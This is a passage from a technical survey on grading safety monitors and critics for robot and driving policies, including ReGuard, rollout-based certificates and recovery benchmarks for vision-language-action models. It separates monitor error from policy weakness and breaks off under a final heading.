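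An exact solution is correct only for the model used to compute it. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) reports simulations of a Dubins car with perfect knowledge of its state and dynamics. A safety filter took control when the car reached the edge of the unsafe set computed on a grid, but the controller acted only at fixed time steps, so the car could cross the edge between steps. Depending on the step length, 5 to 11 runs out of 100 stayed safe. Expanding the unsafe set to allow for one step of delay raised this to between 67 and 89. A judge that reproduced the original grid perfectly would have had zero oracle error, even though about nine in ten runs would still have become unsafe.

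The Dubins car is also useful for testing judges that don't have access to the true state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares a safety filter that uses only images with the grid solution and with a third filter, trained by reinforcement learning on the true state. The third filter differs from the grid solution because of imperfect learning, and the image-based filter's additional error comes mostly from having to work with images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) scores a monitor's verdicts against the grid solution and separately measures how often the whole system stays safe. It also uses the grid solution to pick about 10,000 starting conditions from which safety is possible, so F* is zero for all of them and any crash is avoidable.

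### Learned values against exact ones

Researchers began replacing the grid with reinforcement learning because the grid could not handle realistic robots. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) checked safety values from Q-learning (a method that learns a score for each action in each state) against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, too many for any grid.

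To make the learning converge, they added a discount factor γ to the equation above, which mixes some of the current margin into every value:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

Discounting changes what the judge estimates. Suppose failure will occur in ten steps whatever the policy does, and the margin is 10 until then and −1 at the moment of failure. The true value is −1. With γ = 0.99 the discounted value is about +0.05, so the judge rates the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. The bias shrinks as γ approaches 1. Hsu and colleagues later derived a discounted equation for *reach-avoid* problems, in which the system must also reach a goal, and proved that its errors are always on the cautious side. The proof covers the exact solution of their equation but not a neural network's approximation to it.

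Hsu and colleagues tested the neural version on two Dubins cars, one of which could turn more sharply. Each car had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. Geometry gives the exact answer for this problem, and they found that the learned value did not match it accurately. They also measured monitor error directly by running the learned policy from each state and comparing the outcome with the critic's prediction. The table includes their results for two larger systems: a simulated lunar lander and a game in which one car defends a target against another.

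| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attack and defense game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

A false success is a state from which the critic predicted success but the policy failed. False successes outnumber false failures in every row, as they did for ReGuard.

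Their remedy was to simulate the learned policy instead of relying on the critic's estimate. A successful simulated run proves that success is possible from that state, so the false-success rate is zero. The false-failure rate was 4.8% for the sharper-turning car and 2.5% for the other. Comparing the simulated runs with themselves would produce no errors, so these rates probably compare them with the exact geometric solution. If so, the false-failure rates measure the policy gap, meaning cases where the learned policy failed but a better one would have succeeded.

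For the game, they distinguished "estimation error", the mismatch between the critic's predictions and the outcomes of the policy's own runs, from "approximation error", the gap between the policy and the best one. They measured estimation error from about 11 million states. They could not compute the best policy on a grid, so they kept the learned attacker and tried 59,049 fixed action sequences for the defender. In 33% of the sampled states where the learned defender had lost, at least one sequence stopped the same attacker. About a third of these losses were avoidable, and perhaps more, since the search covered only a small part of what a defender could do. In 1.2% of the states where the learned defender had won, no sequence succeeded. They attribute this to the search making the defender hold each action for several time steps. In those states, the search, which stood in for the best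 policy, did worse than the learned defender, so the measured policy gap was negative.

### ReGuard: one guardrail and three references

ReGuard, the driving guardrail from Pandya and colleagues, works in a world small enough that a near-ideal reference can be computed. The vehicle is again a Dubins car, with deterministic motion and two fixed obstacles. A language model with about a billion parameters reads a text description of the car's position, its heading, and the distances and angles to the obstacles. Every half second it steers left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained it with the reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues, so one network provides both the monitor, which is the score it gives an action, and the recovery policy, which takes the action with the highest score.

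Pandya and colleagues then graded the monitor in three ways.

| Measure | What the monitor judges | Source of the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value F1 | Whether any action can keep the car safe | A privileged monitor that reads the true state | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | A proposed action | The outcome if ReGuard's own recovery policy takes over afterward | True-positive rate 0.99, true-negative rate 0.56 |
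| Conservativeness | A proposed action | Whether the best recovery policy could have stayed safe afterward | False-negative rate 0.01 |

In the last two rows, "positive" means safe, so ReGuard passes 44% of the actions from which its own recovery policy fails. Pandya and colleagues interpret this as ReGuard's values overestimating the recovery policy. If they are right, the monitor error is roughly equal in size to the policy gap and opposite in sign.

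The training method makes this reading plausible. Each update assumes that the best available action will follow at the next step, so the score predicts the outcome for a driver who always chooses correctly. The actual fallback takes the action its imperfect scores rank highest. When the recovery policy drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%, while the privileged controller succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%.

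A rival explanation is that the monitor fails to recognize doomed states. The conservativeness figure can't rule this out, because it counts only unnecessary rejections. We would also need to know how often ReGuard rejects actions from which even the best recovery policy fails. If it rejected close to 100% of them, the 44% would be due to the fallback, but if that share were also 56%, the 44% would be due to the monitor.

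The value F1 score indirectly supports the authors' explanation, although it concerns states and the 56% concerns actions. Three GPT models that rejected most actions all scored exactly 0.29, and a Llama model that passed nearly everything scored 0. These scores fit a test in which "unsafe" is the positive class and about 17% of states are unsafe, because a monitor that called every state unsafe would then score 0.29. If the test works this way, ReGuard's score of 0.99 means that it disagreed with the privileged monitor on only a few states per 1,000 and recognized nearly all the states that the privileged monitor labels doomed.

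The discount factor might also contribute. The training equation in Pandya and colleagues' paper has the same form as the discounted one above, with γ = 0.99, and can make states where failure is unavoidable look safe. But they trained the privileged system with the same algorithm, and its monitor rejected every action from which its own fallback failed, so discounting is unlikely to be the main cause.

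#### How good is the privileged reference?

The privileged controller is a learned approximation, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. It trained for one hour, compared with 66 hours for ReGuard. An F1 score of 0.99 therefore shows that two systems trained by the same method agree. The comparison would not reveal errors that the method causes in both.

It is also unclear how many of the privileged controller's failures were avoidable, even though its scores are perfect. The value F1 of 1.00 compares the privileged monitor with itself, and the accuracy of 1.00 shows only that the monitor can predict what its own controller will do. A controller that crashed needlessly would get the same scores if its monitor predicted every crash. Because the car has only three state variables, a grid solution could, with little computation, separate the starts where failure was unavoidable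 from those where the controller made a mistake.

The accuracy column has a different problem when used to compare systems. Pandya and colleagues scored each monitor on the outcomes of its own fallback, so no two rows share the same correct answers. GPT-5, prompted to act as both monitor and fallback with minimal reasoning, has a true-negative rate of 0.92, well above ReGuard's 0.56. But it passed only 2% of the actions from which it would have recovered, and it failed in 59.4% of runs. A poor fallback makes many ordinary actions count as unsafe, and a monitor that rejects nearly everything is then correct to reject them. If the privileged controller served as ReGuard's fallback, some of the 44% of unsafe actions that ReGuard passed would become safe, and its true-negative rate could rise without any change to the monitor.

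In another experiment, they did swap the parts. They trained a second monitor to predict only whether the next step would be a crash, and paired it with a recovery policy that had learned from the privileged controller's actions. That policy had done well when it drove the whole way, but as the fallback for this monitor it did not substantially improve the success rate. The monitor was the weak part, because its alarms came too late for the policy to recover. With no recovery policy, the same monitor had the lowest failure rate of all, but only because each alarm ended the simulation before the car could crash.

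#### Shopping carts and reluctant drivers

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard on a shopping task where the ideal policy can be found without a solver. The agent can remove up to five items from a cart and must get the total below $50 before checkout. The safest policy removes the five most expensive items, so a cart is doomed exactly when the remaining items total $50 or more. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. Five removals could bring the total down to $31.46, and ReGuard reached $40.94. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven of the eight test carts (87.5%). The success rate alone doesn't show whether the eighth cart was doomed, but its total without the five most expensive items would.

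In a third experiment, a simulated human drove while ReGuard gave spoken-style advice. ReGuard's prompt included the correct action from the privileged controller. The failure rate was 15.1% with an ordinary driver and 46.5% with one who followed only advice that seemed urgent. The safest steering was the same for both drivers, so the difference came from whether they followed the advice.

### The region that a policy keeps safe

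Work on training safer policies uses a similar distinction between what one policy does and what any policy could do. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the *feasible region* of a policy, X^π, as the states from which that policy never breaks a constraint. The *maximum feasible region*, X*, contains every state from which at least one policy never breaks one. In a deterministic world, F^π is zero throughout X^π and F* is zero throughout X*. X^π always lies inside X*, and the policy's failures are avoidable from states that are in X* but outside X^π.

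Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It evaluates the reward that the current policy earns.
2. It identifies the policy's feasible region, using a function that equals γᴺ if the policy first breaks a constraint after N steps and zero if it never does.
3. It improves the policy. Inside the region it seeks more reward without leaving, and outside the region it seeks only to reduce the danger.

For finite, deterministic worlds, Yang and colleagues prove that the feasible region never shrinks and that the largest error in the danger function, relative to the ideal, is multiplied by at most γ per round on average. With γ = 0.99, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds. The neural-network version has no such guarantee and needs a cutoff, so it treats a state as feasible if the function is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, this means that the first violation is at least 230 steps away. Yang and colleagues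 argue that this is reasonable if a system that can avoid violations for long enough can avoid them forever.

The neural version of the method was tested on four small control problems: following another vehicle, keeping to a lane, balancing a pendulum, and flying a quadrotor in a vertical plane. Every test run began in a feasible state, so F* was zero and the violation rate directly measured the policy gap. The method had no violations on any task, while each of the four rival methods had some on at least one. One rival broke the lane constraint from every starting state, even though a safe course existed each time.

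The zeros don't rule out a small unsafe region between the tested starting states. Each task seems to have had only about two dozen of these states, since the reported percentages are multiples of 1/24 for vehicle following and 1/23 for lane keeping. However, Yang and colleagues also plotted the learned regions during training, and these grew until they nearly filled the maximum regions.

That success makes the final policies less useful for comparing the two references. Once X^π equals X*, the on-policy and oracle references agree in every state, and a judge gets the same score from both. A snapshot from the middle of training, when the policy's region is still much smaller than the maximum, would better test which quantity a judge has learned. In four larger robot navigation tasks, violations were close to zero, but Yang and colleagues compared regions only on the small tasks, so it is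 unclear whether the remaining violations were avoidable.

### Problems built around their solutions

Another way to know the optimum is to choose the optimal value function first, then construct a system in which it is correct. This is called *converse optimality*. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) extends the method from deterministic systems to ones with random noise, because few large nonlinear test problems have known solutions.

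In a one-variable example of the method, an agent in state s takes action a, receives a penalty of s² + a², and moves to state f(s) + a. The designer chooses f so that the lowest possible total penalty from s is 2s². The optimal action minimizes a² + 2(f(s) + a)², so it is −(2/3)f(s), and the minimum is (2/3)f(s)². Adding the immediate penalty s² must give 2s², so f(s) must be about 1.22s or −1.22s. Since either sign works, the designer can switch between them from state to state, which makes the world harder to learn without changing the optimal value. With more variables, the designer can choose any rotation instead of just a sign.

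The later *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* provides a certificate for such worlds that anyone can recheck. For each state and action, the certificate adds the immediate cost to the discounted value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one. The result must be zero for the optimal action and zero or more for any other. The learner trains without seeing the solution, which is used only for grading.

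The ranking of five common learning algorithms depended on the task. TD3 came closest to the optimum on simulated robot arms with random starting positions. PPO came closest when the arms always started in the same position, and also on vehicles whose controls act after a delay. If a critic were tested with only one of these policies, the policy gap would therefore vary by task, even though the oracle was exact throughout.

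The benchmark's main score slightly understates that gap. To compute it, the benchmark runs the learned policy for a fixed number of steps, then adds the optimal cost from the state it reaches. The optimal policy correctly scores zero, but for any other policy the score omits mistakes made after the last step, so it is a lower bound on the true shortfall. The shortfall is also measured in accumulated cost, not failures, so grading a safety judge this way would require worlds designed to have a chosen failure probability or safety margin. The paper's extension to value functions with sharp corners could help, because safety values often have them.

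### From small worlds to large ones

ReGuard's error probably has the same direction in systems with more state variables, because a critic whose training assumes the best action at every later step will tend to be too optimistic about a policy that sometimes chooses a worse one. The size of the error is much less likely to stay the same. Hsu and colleagues found that false successes rose from 6.6–7.9% with three state variables to 20–23.3% with six. The larger systems were also different tasks, so the extra variables may not be the only reason.

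*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) shows what an evaluator loses when the grid becomes too large. On a Dubins car, the grid revealed that rival methods had wrongly declared states inside dead ends safe, while the paper's own method had missed some safe states. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, the experimenters tried about a thousand random control sequences from each state and counted it as safe if at least one avoided every obstacle. This test can prove a state safe but not unsafe, because an untried sequence might have worked. The experimenters could still measure how many of the known safe states a judge recognized and how often its own policy crashed from states it had declared safe. But they couldn't tell whether such a crash happened because even the ideal policy would have failed from that state, which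 would be the judge's error, or because the learned policy made a mistake.

Constructed worlds avoid this loss because their solution is still known when the worlds get larger. An arm with n links has 2n state variables, and the quadrotor-inspired task in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking* has 12. An evaluator could add links one at a time and track how a critic's error and the policy gap change. This would test the effect of scale more cleanly than moving from a car to a lunar lander. The results would apply most directly to worlds with similarly simple optimal values, which are very different from open-ended language model tasks.

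## Rollout tests when the ideal policy is unknown

A grid solution is infeasible for most robots, but an evaluator with a simulator can still estimate F^π, and therefore the monitor error, from rollouts. F* remains unknown, so the evaluator cannot tell from a failed run whether a better policy would have avoided the failure.

### Sampling error

If a policy fails with probability F from some state, the share of failures in n runs has a standard error of √(F(1 − F)/n). For 1,000 runs, that is 0.95 percentage points when F is 10% and 0.1 points when F is 0.1%. The safer policy has a smaller standard error, but that error is as large as its failure probability. An evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure from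 a single state.

If the world and the policy are both deterministic, one run is enough to determine whether F^π(s) is 0 or 1. The evaluator can then use the whole budget to cover more states, and the only remaining sampling error comes from which states are sampled.

### Certificates for learned safe sets

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use single runs from many states to certify a learned safety value. Their main example has three Dubins cars, which makes nine state variables. A neural network learns the safety value, which should be positive wherever the cars can avoid each other. The network also supplies a controller, which always steers in the direction that raises the learned value fastest. The test has four steps:

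1. Choose a cut-off and keep every state whose learned value is above it. This is the candidate safe set.
2. Draw N states at random from the set.
3. Run the network's controller from each state and count the runs, k, that end in a collision.
4. Find the smallest ε that satisfies the inequality below.

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer collisions in N runs if a fraction ε of the set were unsafe. If the true fraction were higher than ε, the probability of a count this low would be at most β. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so the risk of an unrepresentative sample is negligible. With no collisions, ε is then about 37/N.

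An earlier version of the method could certify only sets with no collisions, so a few stray errors in the network could raise the cut-off a lot, and running more simulations tended to find more of them. In the three-car example, allowing some collisions increases the safe volume by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81. It also lowers the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, which raises the maximum unsafe share of the certified set 26-fold.

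The formula gives the 99.999% figure when there are no collisions in about 3.7 million runs. Lin and Bansal also give a case with 731 collisions in the same number of runs, an observed rate of 0.020%. The bound is 0.021% at 90% confidence and about 0.027% at their much stricter level, so with this many runs, demanding more confidence raises the bound only a little. But the bound applies to the set as a whole, which could still contain a small pocket of states from which the cars always collide.

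#### A bad value or a bad controller

The test counts failures of one controller, but the theorem is about the ideal value. It bounds by ε the fraction of the set that is doomed, meaning that every controller would crash from those states. The proof links the two using the fact that F* is never above F^π. The network's controller crashes from every doomed state, so the count includes all the doomed states in the sample. It may also include states that a better controller would have survived. All 731 collisions could be of this kind, in which case the network would have been right to call those states safe, but the evaluator would still have to raise the cut-off to exclude them.

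This does no harm if the network and its controller will be deployed together. In that case, the certificate goes beyond the theorem's guarantee by also bounding the share of states from which the installed controller fails. But when we grade the network as a judge of F*, we cannot use k to tell a bad value from a bad controller.

Lin and Bansal's last experiment partly separates monitor error from policy weakness. They retrained the network to predict the outcomes of the original controller's runs, then used it to draw a new safe set for that controller. Because the controller is the same, any growth in the certified set must come from better estimates. The table gives the certified volumes at a safety level of 99.990%.

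| System | Original value | Retrained value |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the original value was so inaccurate that no set passed, even though its controller could land safely from a sizeable region. The controller needs only the direction in which the value rises, so it can work even if the value's level is wrong everywhere. On the simpler landing task, Lin and Bansal found that the network ranked the states correctly but got some of the levels wrong, because some trajectories left the region it had trained on. After retraining, the network is a judge of F^π, so the states it still rejects could be doomed or merely too hard for this controller.

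#### Certifying during a flight

There is time for millions of simulated runs before a drone is deployed, but not while it is flying. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a coarse certified region before deployment, which leaves out many safe states, and certifies more states during flight. When the drone is outside this region, the system draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge and simulates the learned policy from 158 random states in the ball. If any run fails, the system shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and tries again with fresh states, up to a fixed number of attempts. If no run fails, the system treats the ball as certified. The learned policy flies the drone inside the certified regions. Elsewhere, a planner compares many simulated action sequences and steers the drone back toward the nearest certified region.

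They tested this in a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, in which the drone had to overtake an opponent safely before a gate. From 500 random starts, the full system succeeded more often than the learned policy alone, the planner alone or several standard safety filters. In a separate timing test, the planner was active in 38% of control steps, so the certificates left much of the flying to a fallback that has no guarantee.

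The certificate is also far weaker than in the three-car example. It allows up to 10% of the states in a certified ball to fail, with 99.9% confidence. (Smith and colleagues use a looser rule than Lin and Bansal, whose formula would give about 4% for 158 clean runs.) It also applies to states drawn at random from the ball, whereas a drone reaches its states by flying to them. Smith and colleagues point this out and treat the certificate as a guide to when the learned policy can be trusted. That use depends only on F^π, so it doesn't matter whether a better pilot could have saved a failed run.

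### The safety paradox

A judge of F^π learns from the policy's failures, so it has few examples to learn from when the policy is good. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that as a policy gets safer, violations become rarer in its training data, the learned safety function becomes less accurate, and the policy that relies on it becomes less safe again. They call this the *safety paradox*.

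Their safety function is the one from feasible policy iteration: the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the policy first breaks a constraint. If an evaluator estimates it from K independent runs, the first theorem says that the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of N. The second theorem says that, under certain conditions, σ² is at least as large for a safer policy, where "safer" means less likely to move closer to a violation at the next step. A reckless policy heads straight for the violation and takes about the same number of steps each time. A more careful one wanders, so N varies a lot from run to run.

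Yang, Teh and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk. Consider an agent ten steps from a violation. If it steps toward the violation 90% of the time, it arrives after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If it does so 60% of the time, it arrives after 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. (Their appendix overstates the variance by a factor of ten in a case like this, because it multiplies the variance of one stage by L² where the sum of L independent stages needs L. The variance still grows as the agent gets safer.)

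#### A growing bound and a growing error

An upper bound on the error can rise while the error stays the same or falls, so the theorems alone don't establish the paradox. In the random walk, the error can be calculated exactly and compared with the bound. The table uses γ = 0.99 and 100 runs.

| Chance of stepping toward the violation | Bound on the relative error | Actual relative standard error |
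|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35% | 0.27% |
| 60% | 24% | 2.7% |

The bound and the error both increase, so the effect is real in this example, but the bound rises almost 70-fold and the error tenfold. As the evaluator adds independent runs, the true error of their average shrinks toward zero, but the bound's second term stays the same because it does not contain K.

The theorems also cover less than the name suggests. The first applies only to states from which the policy eventually breaks a constraint. The second also requires the state to be far from a violation and both policies to move closer to one at least half the time. Neither theorem covers states from which the policy stays safe forever, which is the behaviour designers hope for in most states. The proofs assume independent runs from each state, but the networks in the experiments learn from their own estimates of the next state. Yang,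 Teh and colleagues argue informally that the result carries over to these networks.

#### A second policy that looks for trouble

The remedy is to train a second policy to break the constraints while staying close to the first. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the second policy starts collecting half of the data, with the total amount unchanged. Each of its samples is weighted according to how likely the original policy would have been to produce it, so that the safety function still estimates the original policy's risk rather than the second policy's.

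The experiments cover 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation and running tasks with hazards or speed limits. On average, the method had the lowest rate of violations among nine algorithms and nearly the highest reward. The cleanest comparison is with the same algorithm without the second policy. Adding the second policy reduced the number of violating steps per episode at the end of training from 0.61 to 0.09 in one navigation task and from 2.23 to 0.33 for a one-legged hopping robot. In a task that involved pushing an object, the number fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but the variation between training runs was larger than this difference. Using the second policy too much can also increase violations. When it started at 50% safe states instead of 95%, average violations across eight tasks rose about sevenfold, possibly because the data had drifted too far from the original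 policy.

Yang, Teh and colleagues also measured the monitor error. In four navigation tasks, they compared the learned function with values calculated from recorded trajectories, using 100,000 states collected after training. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the second policy and were much more spread out without it. In most of the 14 tasks, the data with the second policy contained about ten times as many violations. This is good evidence that richer failure data is associated with a more accurate judge, but less direct evidence for the paradox, because it compares two finished systems with different policies rather than tracking one judge's error as its policy improves.

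If the paradox holds, the policy gap shrinks during training while the monitor error grows in size. Their sum, the oracle error, could stay flat while the judge gets steadily worse at predicting its own policy. Rollouts at several points in training would reveal this.

#### Other sources of failure data

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) produced failures by disturbing the policy instead of training a second one. Their robot arm had learned to grasp objects from demonstrations, which contain no failures. They built a visual simulation of the workspace from 100 photographs, then moved objects by up to 5 centimetres, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, added noise, and nudged the arm toward the edge of its safe region. About 40% of the roughly 500 runs per task failed. The safety score they trained on these runs predicts the lowest safety margin along the policy's own future path, so its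 target is on-policy. The 40% figure does not measure how often the arm fails in ordinary use, and a judge that learned the overall failure rate from these runs would be far too pessimistic.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Conservatism* that a cautious policy can also leave gaps in its learned world model. The policy avoids the states where the model is most uncertain, so the model never improves there. Some of these states matter because a small disturbance could push the policy into them. In their system, an explorer, used only during training, controls 150 of every 500 steps and looks for unfamiliar states from which the main policy seems able to recover.

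### Critics that err on the side of caution

Designers can also accept that the judge will make mistakes and try to make them all in the safe direction. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did this in 2020 with the critic described earlier, which deliberately overestimates the chance of failure. They added a training term that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. If an action's estimated risk is above a threshold, the agent draws another, up to 100 times, and takes the one with the lowest estimate if none qualifies. Across five simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

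When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set a stricter limit on the failure probability, the agents failed less often but took longer to earn high rewards. Failures still occurred even with a limit of zero. Early in training, the critic had too little data to be accurate, and adding pessimism to its poor estimates did not make them reliably pessimistic.

A violation-seeking policy provides information about where failures happen, while pessimism only shifts the estimates. As on the wet ramp, a critic that overestimates risk gets a worse oracle score than an equally inaccurate one that underestimates it, even though overestimating is the safer mistake.

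Raising every estimate can also obscure the differences between states that a policy learns from. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' maps of predicted danger with the true map in a navigation task. It measured how accurately each map showed the direction in which danger increases, which a policy uses to steer away from it. The error was 1.95 for a uniformly pessimistic critic like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 0.58 for an ordinary critic, and 0.10 for a new critic that is pessimistic mainly where it is uncertain and the predicted danger is high. But the uniformly pessimistic critic was best at separating safe areas from unsafe ones, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09 and 0.08 for the other two. It might therefore work well for flagging unsafe areas but poorly for training a policy.

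The effect on behaviour was modest. In the same task, with a cost limit of 5.0, agents had an average cost of 5.65 with the ordinary critic, 5.28 with the pessimistic one and 5.05 with the new one. The reported spreads were between 1.3 and 2.0, so the order could easily be due to chance. On one of the two button-pressing tasks, agents had a lower cost with the uniformly pessimistic critic than with the new one.

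### Rerunning a robot from a saved state

Rollouts from ordinary starting positions show how often a policy fails overall. To learn when a particular run became hopeless, an evaluator has to return to states in the middle of it. In a simulator, the evaluator does this by saving the full state at regular intervals, restoring it later and letting the policy continue.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) did this with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 500 times on ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. It succeeded in 51.6% of runs and failed the rest by reaching the 520-step limit. They then broke the model's internal activity down into 2,048 features and trained a simple classifier to predict failure from them.

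Rogers and colleagues restored 838 saved states from the 51 failed runs that the classifier had not trained on, choosing states around its alarms and sudden rises in its predictions. They continued each state about four times and took the share of successes as its recoverability. The *point of no return* is the first tested state after which recoverability never rises above 10%, which with four continuations means that none succeed.

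#### How early the warnings came

The classifier's AUROC was 0.81 over all time steps. It was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.79, when the comparison included only failures that were still recoverable and successful runs at matching times. Part of the higher figure comes from late time steps. By then most successful runs have ended and almost every run still going is a failure, so a judge can score well without giving a useful warning.

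The table shows the results at different alarm thresholds. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, and an actionable warning is an alarm raised before the point of no return.

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Failures with an actionable warning | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

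None of these settings is satisfactory. The lowest threshold interrupts nearly two-thirds of the runs that would have succeeded, and the highest gives no timely warning in two-thirds of the failures. The middle one is probably the best if interruptions do little harm.

#### What four continuations can show

Four runs give little information about a single state. If the true chance of success is 30%, all four still fail 24% of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24), so a state with a reasonable chance of recovery can look lost. It takes nine runs to bring that probability below 5%. If the true chance is only 5%, at least one of four runs still succeeds 19% of the time, so a state with little chance of recovery can look recoverable.

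The definition gives some protection against unlucky rollouts, because every later state must also show no successes. But recovery is already unlikely in the last few states before the true point of no return, so an unlucky streak there makes the estimated point too early, and some timely alarms count as late. A lucky success after the true point makes the estimate too late, and some late alarms count as timely. Rogers and colleagues describe four continuations as coarse and present their results as support for qualitative conclusions.

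Time limits cause a more systematic error. The continuations had only the steps left in the original run, and only 0.2% succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with 18–23% with 200 left. A robot in a good position can fail this test because it runs out of steps, so Rogers and colleagues excluded points of no return after step 420 from the AUROC comparison. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark that also restarts robots from saved failure states, gives each continuation a new limit of 1,200 steps and checks whether a limit of 600 or 1,800 would change the result.

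The recoverability figures describe a randomised version of the installed policy. OpenVLA normally takes its most likely action, so restarting it from a saved state in a failed run would repeat the failure, and F^π for the original policy is 1 at every such state. To get varied outcomes, Rogers and colleagues had the model sample its actions from its own probabilities. This randomised policy sometimes did better than the original. In one run, the original got stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, and the randomised version occasionally got free. However, the randomised version also dropped objects more often while moving them.

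#### Whether the restored state is the same state

The method depends on accurate restoration. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), which tests how robots cope with changes in the middle of a task, found that restoring a saved simulator state can shift positions by up to a centimetre. The saved state omits hidden quantities such as velocities, and the resulting shift can decide whether a grasp holds. The benchmark instead replays each run with the same random numbers and restores the policy's memory and queued actions. In 293 checks with no change to the task, 283 replays matched the original exactly and 290 had the same outcome. Without such a check, an evaluator could mistake a restoration error for a recovery or a new failure.

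### Handing the state to another policy

A second policy run from the same state puts an upper limit on F*, as an expert who takes over does. If the second policy fails less often than the installed one, the difference between their failure rates is a lower limit on the policy gap.

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for such comparisons, with 2,000 situations in which a robot has gone off course, for example by losing its grip or reaching for the wrong object. To recreate each one, the benchmark resets the task and replays the recorded actions up to that point. The robot's hand and the objects must end up within 2 millimetres of their original positions. Six policies on each of two simulation platforms try to finish the original task from there.

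On the two-armed platform, every test situation came from a failed run by one of four policies. The table compares that policy's recovery rate with the best rate among the other five policies.

| Policy that got into trouble | Situations | Its own recovery rate | Best other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 24 | 17.8% | 58.1% (SmolVLA) |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 19.8% | 70.3% (LingBot-VA) |
| SmolVLA | 83 | 17.3% | 61.5% (Fast-WAM) |
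| π0.5 | 56 | 15.2% | 67.3% (X-VLA) |

In these situations, the average policy gap was at least 40 to 52 percentage points, apart from sampling error. An evaluator who ran only the original policy would have seen it usually fail and might have concluded that most of the situations were nearly hopeless.

SmolVLA recovered from 58.1% of X-VLA's situations and X-VLA from 43.2% of SmolVLA's, although each recovered from less than 18% of its own. This gap does not mean that the other policies are better in general, and much of it comes from how Li, Zhao and colleagues chose the situations. They took them from runs that the original policy had already failed, at the point after which it never got back on track, which puts that policy at a disadvantage. They also kept only situations from which four test policies recovered in 10–90% of attempts, which removed the hopeless ones. The figures show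 that avoidable failures exist and can be common, but not what share of a policy's failures are avoidable.

Choosing the most successful policy for each situation after the fact gives a success rate of 95.6%, compared with 59.5% for the best single policy. The first figure is not a fair estimate of the ideal, because choosing policies after seeing their results favors those that got lucky. If six identical policies each had a 50% chance of recovery and five attempts, the best observed rate would average 77%. Choosing the policy for each situation on one set of attempts and scoring it on another would give a fair estimate.

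The benchmark also shows that where rollouts start can change which policy scores higher. On the second platform, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.8% of runs from normal starting positions but only 48.0% from the off-course situations, while π0.5 succeeded in 94.2% and 64.4%. Anyone who chose a fallback policy by its normal success rate would pick UnifoLM, even though π0.5 is better once things have gone wrong, which is when a fallback takes over.

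#### An expert as the second policy

The second policy can also be a programmed expert. *SimPT* (2026) saves a snapshot at each stage of a robot's task. When a run fails, an expert controller takes over from the most advanced stage, and if it can't finish the task, it tries again from an earlier one. This is meant to collect demonstrations of how to recover, but it also narrows down when the failure became hard to reverse. If the expert succeeds from stage three but fails from stage four, stage three was recoverable, though another controller might still have recovered from stage four.

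#### When an alarm is too late

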